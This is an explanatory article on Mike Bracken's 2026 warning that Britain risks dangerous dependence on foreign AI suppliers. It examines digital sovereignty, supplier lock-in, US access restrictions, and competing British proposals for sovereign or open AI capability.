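# The GOV.UK founder's warning that Britain is dangerously dependent on foreign AI

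## Who gave the warning and what it says

In September 2026 Mike Bracken, a former British civil servant who led the creation of the government website GOV.UK, warned that Britain risks becoming "dangerously dependent" on a handful of foreign technology companies as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through businesses and public services. His warning is part of a debate about digital sovereignty, the ability of a country or organisation to make and carry out its own choices about the technology it relies on. Most people in that debate accept that Britain relies heavily on American companies for AI, but they disagree about how much harm this does and what to do about it. Some want Britain to build alternatives, and others think it should secure its access to foreign systems through alliances and bargaining.

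Others had raised the subject before Bracken that year. In April Liz Kendall, as Technology Secretary, said that Britain could find itself at the "mercy and whim" of a future shaped elsewhere, according to Kaye's *Britain must shape AI future*. In June MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went further in *Rewiring the state* (2026), describing dependence on overseas technology providers as a weakness that adversaries could exploit and finding the government "worryingly comfortable" with its reliance on a few large suppliers.

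### The City AM article

Bracken's warning appeared in City AM, a London business newspaper, on 21 September. In *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*, Koopman (2026) reported Bracken's view that organisations were steadily giving up control of critical systems as they turned to outside technology and AI providers. Bracken told the paper that "institutions rarely lose sovereignty in a crisis" but lose it "one reasonable decision at a time". He said the biggest risk for many organisations is not that somebody takes control away from them but "that they gradually give it away".

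The safest reading is that the words "dangerously dependent" are Bracken's and the claim built around them is a paraphrase. Koopman puts the two words in quotation marks in the headline and the opening sentence, which by newspaper convention means that Bracken used them, but doesn't quote a full sentence of Bracken's in either place. The words about a handful of foreign tech companies are Koopman's. The headline, in which Britain "is" dangerously dependent, is also stronger than the opening sentence, in which it "risks becoming" so.

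This matters because the longer quotations are about institutions in general and don't mention Britain or foreign companies. City AM may have turned a remark about management into one about geopolitics, but it probably didn't change the meaning much, because Bracken's employer, the consultancy Public Digital, had made the argument about Britain a year earlier. The firm's *The UK needs to understand digital sovereignty* (2025) argued that Britain risked losing control over its own policymaking by depending on "monopolist international platforms", and blamed decades of outsourcing for a weak starting position.

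Koopman presented the warning alongside new figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). In June 2026, 35 per cent of British businesses with at least ten employees were using AI, up from about 12 per cent in 2023. Only 12 per cent of those using AI had developed the software themselves. The figures do not distinguish British suppliers from foreign ones, so Koopman also cited the ONS's observation that the leading providers of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models on which companies build many other products), such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are American. British companies therefore probably license much of the technology they use and own little of it.

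### Bracken, the Government Digital Service and GOV.UK

The newspaper's label "Founder of GOV.UK" simplifies the site's history. At the start of the 2010s the British government ran hundreds of separate websites. Citizens used Directgov and businesses used Business Link, while ministries and agencies each kept their own sites. In 2010 the entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox reviewed Directgov for the government and recommended a single point of access, run by a central team with authority over what departments put online. The Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 to do the work.

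Bracken, who had run digital development at the Guardian, took charge that July. The idea of a single site was not his, and a small team had already published a prototype in May. He led the organisation that turned it into a public service. GOV.UK replaced Directgov and Business Link in October 2012, and over the next two years GDS's designers, developers and writers moved the websites of the ministries and some 300 agencies onto it. Bracken was in charge, but credit for GOV.UK also belongs to the team and to the ministers who backed it against reluctant departments.

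GDS hired its own technical staff at a time when departments mostly bought whole systems from large contractors, and it published much of its code for anyone to reuse. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, counts GOV.UK as a British success, "forked and used by many of Britain's friends and allies", meaning that they copied and adapted the code.

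So Bracken's record gives him some authority on whether a state can take back work it had handed to suppliers, but less on AI itself. A publishing website needs capable people and ordinary servers, while a frontier model, one of the most capable foundation models at a given time, needs computing power that very few companies in the world can pay for. GDS never had to compete at that level.

Bracken left government in 2015 to become chief digital officer of the Co-operative Group, the retailer and funeral business. Several senior GDS colleagues left around the same time. He is now a partner at Public Digital, and Tech Monitor has also interviewed him in that role about the government's relations with cloud companies.

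### Public Digital and the book

Public Digital advises governments, companies and charities on how to run their technology. Bracken wrote *Digital Sovereignty: The Power to Decide* with his Public Digital colleagues Andrew Greenway, James Stewart, Lauren Kahn and Raine Lester. The book argues that institutions lose control through a long run of ordinary decisions, and Bracken made the same argument to City AM.

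Sources conflict on when the book was published. Barnes & Noble's *Digital Sovereignty* (2026) lists a release date of 15 September 2026, and London Publishing Partnership's *Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a listing for the publisher's own edition, gives the same date as approximate. Both are forecasts from before publication. Bracken (2026), in *Thoughts on ‘The Geopolitics of Digital Sovereignty’*, wrote in August that the book would come out "this October", and Public Digital did not issue its press release, *Leading Technology Consultancy Public Digital Warns Institutions Are Losing Control* (2026), until 29 September. An author's later statement is better evidence than a bookseller's early one, so October is more likely, though the exact day is uncertain. If so, the City AM article ran shortly before the book appeared, when its authors most wanted attention.

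Besides the book, they also sell advice, and an executive who believes their organisation is drifting into dependence is a likely client. In August Bracken called digital sovereignty "a core focus for us at PD". Public Digital's *Digital Sovereignty*, the firm's page for the book, describes them as people who "advise CEOs and political leaders around the world" and offers what leaders will wish they had read before their last big technology contract renewal. Earlier in the year the firm published another volume, on how leaders can regain control of technology decisions, which it announced in Public Digital's *A leadership guide for navigating the AI era* (2026).

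That commercial interest may shape the diagnosis, though it does not make the warning false. A consultancy sells help with decisions, and its partners blame the problem on decisions, whereas a chip company or a builder of data centres would probably blame something else. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which has no such product to sell, agrees on the basic fact of reliance. It reached its view of the public sector's suppliers three months before Bracken spoke to City AM. The government is not hostile to the book either. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, praised it on the cover as "clear eyed in its understanding of sovereignty".

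### The layers beneath an AI service

An AI service has several layers, and the suppliers at each may come from different countries. A country can therefore rely on foreign suppliers for some layers but not others.

Suppose a resident asks a council's online assistant when the bins will be collected after a bank holiday. The chat window is part of an application that takes the question, looks up the council's own pages and displays the reply. The application sends the question to a foundation model, which composes the answer. The model runs on specialist chips in a data centre, where the assistant's supplier normally rents space from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing, storage and software over the internet. People work at every level, from the council's web team to the engineers who keep the machines running. Together, these layers form the AI supply chain.

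The lower layers are usually foreign. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the specialist chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are American, and so are the leading model companies that the ONS named. Control of computing power is also concentrated. According to Kaye, Kendall said in April that five companies held 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year before.

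British work is most common at the application layer, where a local firm or the council's own staff may well have written the assistant. But there are large exceptions. Palantir, one of the suppliers that worried the MPs, along with Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, is an American company whose data-analysis software belongs to this layer.

Dependence on foreign companies can be hard to see. A data centre in Slough may belong to a Seattle company, which has to obey American law. A council may have just one contract, with a British firm, and still rely on foreign companies for the model, the cloud and the chips, even though its purchasing records would list a domestic supplier.

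### Three meanings of dependence

People in this debate use "dependence" for three different conditions, and often slide from one to another within a paragraph.

The mildest form of dependence is using foreign products. The council's assistant is dependent in this way from its first day, and so is almost every business in the ONS count that relies on an American model. This form is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because countries buy most things from one another without harm. *Digital Sovereignty*, Bracken's own book with Greenway and colleagues, does not object to it. On the publisher's page, they write that "the goal is not independence", since no institution operates alone, and ask whether an institution is choosing whom it depends on, and on what terms.

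A council can also find itself unable to replace what it uses. If the assistant's supplier doubles the price, the increase is only a nuisance when the web team can connect the application to another model within a week, but the council has to pay it if the people who understood the system have left and nobody can extract the records. This is usually called lock-in, where leaving costs so much that the customer stays even on worse terms. It has little to do with nationality, since a supplier in Leeds could do the same. Public Digital's *A sample from Digital Sovereignty* gives the example of an airline whose staff can configure the supplier's booking system but could not replace it. The Bennett School (2025), a public-policy school at Cambridge, describes how procurement can lead a government to this point, when the first vendor it selects becomes the only viable one.

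UKCloud, the best-placed British cloud company, went bust in 2022. Andrew Forzani, the government's chief commercial officer, told MPs that this had left the American giants as the only workable option, and conceded that "we do not actually have as much leverage as we think we might", according to Tech Monitor. He did not think the relationship unhealthy. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), by Cambridge researchers at ai@cam, is more pessimistic about where Britain is heading. It warns that British investment could end in "managed dependence", with temporary access to technology instead of lasting capacity.

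A council could also lose the product because someone else decides to withdraw it, even if the council has done nothing wrong and the supplier is content. A foreign government could impose an export control, a legal restriction on supplying a technology abroad, or the company could stop serving a market. Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, reported that George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, argued in October 2026 that the country needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that could be cut off.

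Being able to switch models easily offers only partial protection against withdrawal. A council that can move between three American models in an afternoon has almost no lock-in, but a single order from Washington could still take away all three. If the council instead uses an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own machines, a foreign developer cannot easily remove the council's copy, but the council may still struggle to replace the application it has built around it.

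Foreign access to data often comes up in the same discussion, but it is a separate problem because the service keeps running while the customer loses confidentiality. The House of Lords Library, Parliament's research service for peers, cites the British cloud company Civo on the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can request data that US providers hold anywhere in the world, with no legal requirement for the provider to tell the customer. Civo competes with those providers, so it has an interest in raising the issue.

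Bracken's quoted remarks to Koopman most closely describe an inability to replace a supplier. He considers the slow surrender of control a greater danger than somebody seizing it. Someone who read only the headline, with its phrase "foreign AI", would more likely think of the AI being switched off from another country.

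## Bracken's argument that control is lost through ordinary decisions

In *Digital Sovereignty: The Power to Decide*, Bracken and his co-authors argue that a series of ordinary decisions can leave an organisation unable to replace what it uses. Each choice is easy to defend on its own, and the loss of control becomes obvious only when a supplier demands something the organisation wants to refuse.

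### Agency and capacity

The sample of the book released by Public Digital defines digital sovereignty as "the agency and capacity of any organisation to make deliberate, informed choices" about its digital future. The firm's *Our view on digital sovereignty* (2025) had explained both terms a year earlier. Agency is the power to set a direction instead of being pushed along by circumstances. Capacity is the competence to choose well, which requires not only programmers but also leaders who understand how digital systems work, procurement staff who can write suitable contracts, and policymakers who know the consequences of choosing one technology over another.

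An organisation can have agency but lack capacity, as when a minister is free to decide and has a large budget, but nobody in the ministry can judge a cloud contract. The minister will then probably sign whatever the supplier drafts. A hospital with excellent engineers has capacity, but it has little agency if a national contract obliges it to use a particular records system.

A House of Commons briefing has used the definition. Public Digital said in *Products, platforms, protocols* (2026) that it was delighted the briefing had treated the definition as canonical. A month later, its *PD Newsletter #106* (2026) said only that the definition had "featured" in the briefing, which is the safer description.

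The definition seems to count an organisation as sovereign even if it knowingly becomes dependent. In another story in the sample, a global technology company offers a small education charity a free platform for tracking school attendance. The terms let the company pool data from all its charity partners, and the company is in the news because people used its tools to spread misinformation in three neighbouring countries. The charity has no other offer. If its director reads every clause and signs anyway, the choice is deliberate and informed, but the charity still depends on the company.

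Public Digital's team answer this on the publisher's page for the book, where they describe what matters as the ability to decide "and to keep deciding as conditions change". By that standard, the director's care when signing counts for less than whether the charity could leave a year later.

### How renewals add up

The airline story in Public Digital's sample shows most clearly how an organisation can lose control through ordinary decisions. A chief technology officer has 90 days to answer a supplier that has run the airline's booking, ticketing and crew systems for 22 years. The supplier has sent 756 pages of revised terms that would let it combine passenger data from fourteen client airlines, three of them direct competitors, so rivals could benefit from what the airline knows about its own customers. The story is an illustration, not a documented case. The sample names no airline, supplier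 or date, so its figures are not evidence about real airlines.

The airline renews its contract for another year because the current system works and switching looks risky, and it does this 22 times. Each renewal is also a decision not to build anything, and the engineers who understood the system eventually leave. Their successors can adjust the supplier's settings but could not write a replacement. When the supplier then asks for new terms, the airline has 90 days, about half the time it would need just to assemble a team that could start on an alternative.

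The argument contains no figures, but invented ones help show how sensible decisions can produce a bad result. Suppose that leaving a supplier costs £10 million and then saves £2 million a year. Leaving is worthwhile over ten years, but a manager with a three-year budget sees only £6 million of savings against a £10 million bill, and renews. If the cost of leaving rises by £1.5 million a year as the customer loses knowledge, it reaches £25 million after a decade, and leaving then loses money even over ten years. The supplier could also raise its annual price by almost £500,000 before a customer with a ten-year plan would gain by leaving.

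The authors blame inertia, sustained by fear that looks like prudence. But their own story gives some support to that fear. The last airline to leave this supplier spent four years and hundreds of millions trying, and a system failure then stranded 140,000 passengers. A manager who had heard about that might have good reasons to renew. The stories in the sample are also all about organisations in trouble. An airline that renewed for 22 years and got good service would probably be left out, so the examples don't show how often renewal is a mistake.

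Public Digital's *Building your company's digital sovereignty* (2025) advises companies to make it cheaper to switch suppliers before they need to. It recommends that they find out where change would cost them most, then add a second vendor or run an open-source system alongside the commercial one. It also points out that automation and rigorous testing, which many companies have already paid for, make it much cheaper to try a second cloud provider.

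Keeping an alternative ready still costs money every year, and Public Digital has not explained how a poor organisation should choose. The firm's *The digital sovereignty dialogue* (2025) lists questions from CV Madhukar, who runs the development organisation Co-Develop and later endorsed the book, about which choices countries should make when capacity is short and what they must give up to gain more agency. The firm called these questions the heart of the issue but did not answer them, and suggested mapping existing dependencies as a first step.

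Researchers at Cambridge's ai@cam, who have no stake in the book, partly support Bracken's argument. They expect public services that adopt AI for efficiency to default to established technology companies, which would deepen Britain's dependence and leave British AI companies without the large early customers they need to grow. The researchers are warning about where policy could lead and have not measured this effect. They also blame missing government policy more than timid managers.

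### Why AI might speed this up

Public Digital argues that AI shortens the time between a postponed decision and its consequences. Organisations are adding AI tools to systems whose dependencies they do not understand, while customers and citizens expect faster improvement. An airline that could once put off a decision for another year may now fall behind its competitors.

The figures Koopman reported alongside Bracken's warning suggest another reason. Among British businesses using AI, 45 per cent relied on free-to-use software, slightly more than the 43 per cent that bought external or ready-made products. A free tool may need no contract or purchasing review, and it has no renewal date when somebody might ask whether to keep it, so the decisions to adopt and keep it are even smaller than the ones Bracken describes.

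AI could also erode the skills of staff who stay. The firm's April newsletter includes an article by Benn Gooch, a GP who stopped using AI to write his appointment notes because he came to believe writing them was part of his clinical thinking. If he is right, GPs who leave their notes to AI could lose some of their skill.

But the same Public Digital newsletter reports that public servants in Alberta, Canada, are using AI to save 95 per cent of the cost of rebuilding critical old government systems. If savings of that size are common, AI weakens the most important part of the mechanism, because the airline's technology officer could afford to replace the booking system. A government that rebuilds this way also comes to rely on whoever supplies the AI. Even so, the claim that AI speeds up the loss of control is less certain than the authors suggest, and it probably holds better for new AI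 tools than for the old systems beneath them.

### Why the authors reject isolation

Bracken and his co-authors disagree that organisations should therefore take their technology back in-house. On the page for the book, Public Digital calls the urge to bring systems in-house and reduce outsourcing "a dangerous instinct".

According to Public Digital, an organisation that tried to own every layer of its technology would face extreme expense, cut itself off from innovation elsewhere and end up with systems that work badly with other people's. The firm says much of the work would also be wasted, citing a 2013 warning by Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, against "undifferentiated heavy lifting", meaning work that every company needs but none can use to stand out. Amazon makes money when companies take this advice, and Public Digital adds that thoughtless reliance strips an organisation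 of agency just as wholesale outsourcing does. The firm instead advocates "intelligent dependence", in which an organisation decides what to depend on, under which conditions and for how long.

Public Digital's *Building digital sovereignty* (2026) describes a purely sovereign set of technologies as largely a myth and argues that choosing a domestic provider only moves the lock-in to a different company. A few large domestic suppliers could behave just as the foreign ones do.

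Public Digital does want governments to build some things. It recommends that they run their busiest digital services themselves and share common platforms, such as GC Notify, the Canadian government's messaging service, and Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. It also recommends open protocols such as openEHR, a public standard for health records, which makes it harder for one supplier to impose changes on a hospital. At a Public Digital event in January, the academic David Eaves compared this approach to the railways, where private companies could own the track as long as they agreed on its width.

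Bracken had taken a more national line in a Financial Times article in September 2025, republished as Public Digital's *The UK needs to understand digital sovereignty as we enter the AI era* (2025). He called for Britain to back its own AI companies with capital and ring-fenced public markets, and complained that "we appear to be takers, not makers". This is consistent with the book if a British company becomes one option among several, but not if the protected market leaves a ministry with a single British supplier, which is the lock-in the firm warned about five months later. People who quote Bracken's warning to argue for a national AI champion can therefore find much more support in the article than in the book.

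His co-author Greenway has also questioned whether governments can follow the advice. In *The Case Against Government Reform*, an October 2026 podcast episode, Buerkli introduced him as arguing that many government institutions cannot be reformed, only replaced. If so, telling the leaders of an existing ministry to build its capacity will often fail. GDS is some evidence for Greenway's view, because the Cabinet Office created a new organisation instead of waiting for the departments to improve.

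### What changes when the subject is a country

The stories in the sample are about single organisations, but Bracken wrote about states in his 2026 review of a collection of 27 academic essays on the geopolitics of digital sovereignty. Progressive Geographies' *The Elgar Companion to the Geopolitics of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes the volume as mixing digital and political geography with law, computer science and economics. Bracken called the collection the definitive work on the subject, and disclosed that he and one of its editors, Frédérick Douzet, sit on a technology group convened by President Macron.

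Bracken was most struck by how many national positions seemed "logically untenable in the long term". The United States wants an open internet dominated by its companies and security power, but it also uses other countries' reliance on that internet to get its way. European governments want foreign companies to supply their industries with digital tools without competing with those industries, which Bracken calls a "cake and eat it" approach. He also thinks Britain looks isolated and has barely engaged with questions that other countries have argued over for years.

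These positions may contradict themselves, as he says, but contradictory policies can last for decades. The eventual failure of the American policy would do little to help a country that had lost access in the meantime.

The review's best evidence for the book is the failure of the French government's plan for a sovereign cloud in the early 2010s. Clotilde Bomont, who wrote the chapter on it, blames politicians who did not understand cloud technology, which is a failure of capacity in Bracken's sense. However, the sums Bracken quotes next suggest another explanation, that ministers would have been far outspent even if they had understood the technology. A later European cloud project, launched in December 2020 and approved in 2023, was to receive up to €1.2 billion of public money and €1.5 billion of private investment. Bracken notes that Amazon is spending over €50 billion in France and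 Spain in 2026 alone, more than eighteen times as much.

Luca Belli, whose research programme is based at the FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro, gives a similar account that starts from the country. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026), he agrees with Bracken that most countries cannot be self-sufficient, because AI production is extremely specialised and needs enormous capital. He proposes to build sovereignty on the three pillars in his title. Agency is also half of Public Digital's definition. Interoperability usually means that systems from different makers can work together, and openness usually means that outsiders can inspect, reuse and adapt a technology.

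Belli considers a country sovereign if it can understand, develop and regulate AI systems. His framework covers eight layers: data, software and models, computing power, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and AI safety. A council can map its contracts and train its buyers, as Public Digital recommends, but it can do almost nothing about the national supply of computing power or electricity. A single buyer also cannot make its suppliers' systems work together unless the suppliers agree or a government forces them to.

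Public Digital's proposals on platforms and protocols are similar to Belli's second and third pillars, so the two accounts differ less in their remedies than in who would carry them out. On the narrower question of Britain's reliance on foreign AI, Belli's account is more useful because it includes the layers where that reliance is heaviest.

### Foreign suppliers or any supplier

The loss of control the book describes, like lock-in in general, happens the same way whatever the supplier's nationality. The summary at the top of the firm's press release, *Leading Technology Consultancy Public Digital Warns Institutions Are Losing Control*, also refers to dependence on "technology providers", with no mention of where they are.

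In one story from Public Digital's sample, a health ministry fails to track a viral outbreak because its health records, pharmacy logs and hospital admissions sit in separate systems. Ministers had approved a plan to connect them years before, but money was tight and officials kept postponing the work. The official responsible for the ministry's data had supported the delay. The ministry lost its ability to respond because of its own inaction. The story involves no supplier, and choosing a British, American or state-owned one would have made no difference.

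Public Digital treats foreign risk as one among several. It warns companies that sanctions, tariffs or export controls could make services more expensive or harder to get, and lists this alongside the everyday risk of failing customers because nobody understands the systems. It adds that a local data centre does not make a company safe if all the software inside comes from elsewhere.

Their argument that a domestic supplier only relocates the dependence overlooks Parliament's power to regulate a British monopoly, cap its prices or, in an extreme case, take it over. Parliament has much less power over a company whose headquarters, engineers and most important assets are in the United States. Customers locked into a British supplier may be no happier than those locked into an American one, but the government has more ways to help them.

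Foreign dependence can also cause problems suddenly. In its 2025 account of digital sovereignty, Public Digital mentions Kenya, where cuts to funding from USAID, the American aid agency, put critical health data held on US-based servers at risk. This example is in tension with Bracken's remark that institutions rarely lose sovereignty in a crisis. He could reply that the crisis only exposed earlier decisions about where to keep the data. That is a fair answer, but he would be conceding that another government's decision can suddenly turn a weakness that built up slowly into an emergency.

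### When every supplier faces the same government

Careful purchasing protects buyers against a supplier by letting them switch to another. It does not protect them against a government that can restrict all the suppliers, as in the case of the council and its three American models. This is the most serious problem in applying the book's argument to AI, and the danger became much easier to imagine after the American restrictions of June 2026.

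Public Digital's reply draws on a test from Hermann Hauser, who helped found the chip designer Arm. Hauser asks whether a country has the critical technologies itself, whether it can get them from several countries, and, if it must rely on a monopoly, whether it has guaranteed and unlimited access. At least one answer must be yes. Public Digital applies the same questions to companies, though it admits parts of the test are "a tall order for almost any organisation".

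The second question addresses the problem directly because it is about the number of countries, whereas an ordinary purchasing policy would be about the number of suppliers. A buyer with two American models and a French one would pass more easily than a buyer with five American models. But a buyer who understands Hauser's test can still fail it if only American companies sell a model good enough for the job.

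For governments, Public Digital recommends an "escalation ladder", a credible response prepared for each stage of a dispute to deter the other side from going further. This is sensible, but a response is credible only if it would harm the other side's interests. The think tank IPPR doubts that Britain has enough to bargain with alone. Its November 2026 report *Locked in*, by Roa Powell, Nayana Prakash and Carsten Jung, concludes that even ambitious reform is unlikely to give Britain sole control of a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that others cannot do without. It recommends pooling capability with other middle powers, countries with real technical strength that do not lead in frontier AI. Public Digital also favours joint work between countries, including cloud systems that operate across borders, but no single council or company can arrange this.

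An organisation can still prepare for losing the service. Public Digital points to recent cyber attacks, where organisations locked out of their systems faced catastrophe if they had no minimal alternative. It suggests that changing a business process or returning to manual work can get an organisation through a short crisis. A council whose assistant stops working can put the bin dates on its website and answer the telephone, but a company that has built its main product on a frontier model has no manual version to return to.

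## The case for building British and open alternatives

In 2026 several groups concluded that Britain needs AI capability of its own, but they disagree about what kind. MPs want the government to decide what Britain should own, while technology companies want £20 billion for data centres, power and models. The head of the Alan Turing Institute would settle for small, nationally owned models. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online, prefers software that anyone can use and change, wherever its developers live.

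### The MPs' demand for a plan

The MPs made their case in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July. Their inquiry was mostly about using British science in foreign policy. Their chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons two days later that they had looked at health and life sciences, quantum technology and space (her statement is reproduced in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, 2026). AI was not among the fields they chose to study. The inquiry had been running for fourteen months when the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. The MPs could draw on five public hearings and over 50 written submissions when they criticised the government's planning, but their warning about AI probably owes most to the US restrictions.

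They found that the government had no "coherent strategic framework" for science partnerships, meaning one that names the priority countries and technologies and the results it expects. The last Conservative government had attempted one, which distinguished between technologies that Britain should own, those it should develop with others and those it only needed to access. Labour had not mentioned this framework in any of its publications, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

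Onwurah thinks the framework is a useful foundation but too general to guide decisions. In AI, for example, Britain might want to own the model that a hospital uses, share a data centre with France and buy the chips, so a single label for all of AI would not help an official choose between these options.

Ministers regarded sovereignty as leverage and believed a country could have a sovereign capability without owning every layer beneath it, as Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* explains. The MPs think the June restrictions exposed the weakness of this position, because an allied government had cut off access. University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* quotes their warning that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies". Onwurah told the Commons that the episode proved "there is actually a kill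 switch".

Onwurah also gave an example of what an ally can demand in return for favours. In a deal on pharmaceuticals, Britain won exemptions from American tariffs but appears to have made commitments that affect core domestic policy. She objected that British patients' needs should come first when the NHS decides what to pay for medicines. Computer Weekly reported that in an earlier debate she had cited Elon Musk's decision to turn off Ukraine's Starlink satellite service during an attack on Russian forces, a case where a company's owner, not a government, withdrew the technology.

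The restriction that Washington lifted on 1 July shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it will. The MPs want the government to define technology sovereignty, especially for AI, and to identify the most important dependencies in its supply chains. Ministers would then choose a balance between domestic capability, reliance on trusted partners and membership of wider groups of allies. The MPs did not conclude that Britain should build everything. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* quotes the call for ministers to be "realistic about what is achievable".

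The committee also wants to prevent promising companies from leaving. It recommends investment funds run by people who understand the technology, and government contracts that give young companies early revenue. Onwurah called the loss of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought, one of the things Britain should regret most.

The government had refused to publish a list of the technologies that need British investment. Keir Starmer, then the outgoing prime minister, said publishing it would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". The MPs replied that secrecy probably hid little from Russia and China while leaving British companies "in the dark". As a compromise, they suggested that ministers share the list in confidence with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. This could improve the government's own purchases, but start-ups deciding what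 to develop still wouldn't see the list.

The committee leaves ministers to choose the layers, and Onwurah did not say what their choice would cost when she addressed the Commons. The day before, the Technology Secretary had told the committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power. Onwurah welcomed the clarity. Those three technologies are the most expensive parts of the supply chain, so a government that pursued them would soon need a very large budget.

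### What industry wants for £20 billion

On 28 September, a week after City AM published Bracken's warning, Koopman (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* that a group of technology executives had written an open letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. They asked for a budget of more than £20 billion over five years. That is about £4 billion a year, and the total is forty times the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund.

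*UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) lists three sources for the money: public investment, guaranteed government purchases, and co-investment, in which private companies invest alongside the state. Taxpayers would therefore not necessarily provide all of it, and the cost to the Treasury depends heavily on the split between the three.

The money would buy computing power, electricity supply, data centres and networks for the government, defence, universities and important industries. These are in the lower layers of the supply chain, where Britain depends most on foreign companies. The signatories also want support for British models in cyber security, defence, science and public services. They ask for changes to planning law and energy policy, and for faster government purchasing for urgent national needs. They want a capability plan within 90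 days and a ten-year cross-party strategy, so that companies can invest without fearing that the next government will change course.

The list does not include chip manufacturing. A British-owned data centre would still buy its processors from Nvidia or a competitor, so an American export control could stop it from expanding, though Washington would find it much harder to switch off machines already installed. The signatories also want to ensure that critical infrastructure does not rely on a single model or set of technologies. That demand has little to do with British ownership, since a water company could meet it with two American models.

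The companies behind the letter stand to gain from it. Cosine, a British AI company about three years old, coordinated the signatures and is developing a model called Lumen Sovereign. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that eleven organisations, including HSBC, Lloyds and BAE Systems, had signed memoranda of understanding to help shape the model. Three of the eleven, BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech, later also signed the letter. If the government funded British models, Cosine would be an obvious candidate for the money.

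Other signatories include the computer maker HPE, the software company Kainos and the consultancies PA Consulting and Sopra Steria. They sell equipment or services that such a programme would need. Their interest is a reason to ask for an independent estimate before accepting the £20 billion figure, though it doesn't make them wrong about Britain's needs, and companies that build data centres probably know what one costs.

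Of these companies, HPE is American, Leonardo is Italian, Sopra Steria is French and Telefónica Tech belongs to a Spanish group, so a programme for British sovereignty could pay foreign suppliers. It could still serve its purpose, because Parliament has more power over a data centre in Wales than over one in Virginia, whoever built it. But the involvement of foreign companies shows why the MPs wanted sovereignty defined before the government started spending.

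A month after the letter, the trade body UKAI, which represents more than 270 AI businesses, complained more about the lack of a strategy than about the amount of money. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, warned before the autumn Budget that Britain could become a "vassal state", dependent on the countries that control AI infrastructure. *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) opened with the phrase "dangerously dependent", which City AM had attributed to Bracken five weeks earlier.

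Flagg welcomed the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, its Sovereign AI Fund and its AI Hardware Plan, but said that "nothing joins them together". For example, one public fund might invest in a British chip designer while every public data centre orders from Nvidia. A single strategy could make the data centres customers of the British designer, but it could also leave them with worse chips, the usual risk when a government buys from a company it has invested in.

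The trade body UKAI wants one strategy to cover the models, computing infrastructure and services that British companies now get from abroad. It asked the Chancellor, John Healey, for substantial funding, but Flagg gave no figure in his warning. UKAI's members include companies that would hope to win the resulting contracts. Support also came from outside UKAI. Charlotte Wilson of the cyber security company Check Point called piecemeal funding "tactical at best" and wanted the plan written into the defence budget, Woollacott (2026) reported in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*.

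UKAI's example was a recent Google Cloud outage that it said had affected banks, businesses and courts. The outage is a weak argument for British ownership, since a British data centre can fail too, but a better one for using more than one supplier, which Bracken's colleagues at Public Digital recommend.

### Williamson's nationally owned models

George Williamson, who took over the Alan Turing Institute in 2026, wants much less than the companies do. "We shouldn't depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control," he told the Guardian in October, Stan reported. The word "solely" allows Britain to keep using American models, but Williamson wants the country to also have some AI it can use without anyone's permission.

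His background helps explain the emphasis. He previously ran the government unit that makes gadgets for Britain's spy agencies, and he made national resilience the institute's main focus after the government, its largest funder, demanded a change of direction. He said AI is now built into defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare. He mentioned commercial pressures as well as the American restrictions. A company that needed its computing power for better-paying customers could indeed cut off a British hospital without any order from Washington.

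Williamson accepts that the institute cannot match the budgets of the big AI laboratories, so he suggests that it develop smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use. He thinks Britain can be ambitious "without trying to copy what frontier labs are doing". Britain would own the models but leave the chips, and perhaps the data centres, to others. Smaller models need less computing power to train and run, so they should cost far less than a frontier model, although Williamson did not give a figure. The institute would do the work, so it would benefit if the government adopted his idea.

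The GOV.UK founder is most worried about defence, hospitals and infrastructure, but the first users of the models he proposes would be start-ups. A start-up can build useful products on a modest model, and some of those products might eventually reach a hospital. But a hospital that suddenly lost its frontier model would need a replacement that staff had already tested on the same tasks. That testing would have to be paid for every year, even if the replacement was never used.

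### The Open Rights Group and shared technology

In *Tech Giants and Giant Slayers* (2026), Jim Killock, the executive director of the Open Rights Group, doubts that British ownership would last, because British technology companies often hope to sell themselves to an American giant. The Dutch government signed contracts with a domestic cloud provider, Solvinity, to reduce its legal exposure, but the American company Kyndryl then bought Solvinity. By Killock's count, foreign buyers made 55 per cent of acquisitions of British technology companies in 2025. Ministers can block some takeovers on national security grounds, which could protect a few essential companies, but founders might then find it harder to attract investors who want to sell one day.

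Killock also objects, as does Public Digital, that a British supplier can lock in its customers as easily as a foreign one. He is sceptical of the "sovereign cloud" services that American companies offer, in which a local partner runs the American software in separate data centres. The American company still controls the software, and American law could eventually force it to stop providing updates.

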